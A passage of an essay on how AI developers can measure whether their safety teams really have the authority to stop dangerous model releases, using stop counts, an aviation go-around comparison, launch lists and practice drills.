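The number of releases a safety team stops can be a misleading measure of how well it works. Suppose two developers each plan 100 releases, ten of which start out dangerous. At the first company, the safety team sees each model only at the end, stops five of the dangerous ones and misses the other five. At the second, safety staff work with the engineers from the start and fix eight of the dangerous models before the final review, where they stop the remaining two. The first company's team stops more releases, but that company releases five dangerous models while the second releases none.

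A low number of stops can be a bad sign as easily as a good one. Staff may have given up objecting, or nobody may have told them about the problems. A high number might mean that the team is alert, that the engineers are careless or that the tests raise too many false alarms. The count also depends on how a stop is defined. Havinga and his colleagues would include a repair crew handing over a job because its shift was ending, while Perez would exclude a company withdrawing a system only after the harm was over.

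The go-around figure is more informative because it starts with the occasions on which pilots should have stopped. A developer could similarly list every launch for which a required test was unfinished, a safeguard had changed since testing, or someone had objected in writing. For each, it could record whether the launch went ahead, who decided, and what anyone later learned about the model. Thursday's launch would be on the list whatever the safety lead did. If the list had 30 launches after two years and 29 had gone ahead on schedule, the board would have good reason to ask why.

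A developer could also run drills. With the board's agreement, someone could put the wrong filter version in the paperwork for a practice launch and see whether anybody notices, whether that person stops the launch, and how long it takes. Participants would have to believe the launch was real, or they would stop it much too readily.

The company could record whether each hold ended because someone met the stated condition, because someone changed the condition, or because the launch date arrived. If most holds end because the launch date arrived, the safety team has very little stop authority, even if it often stops releases.
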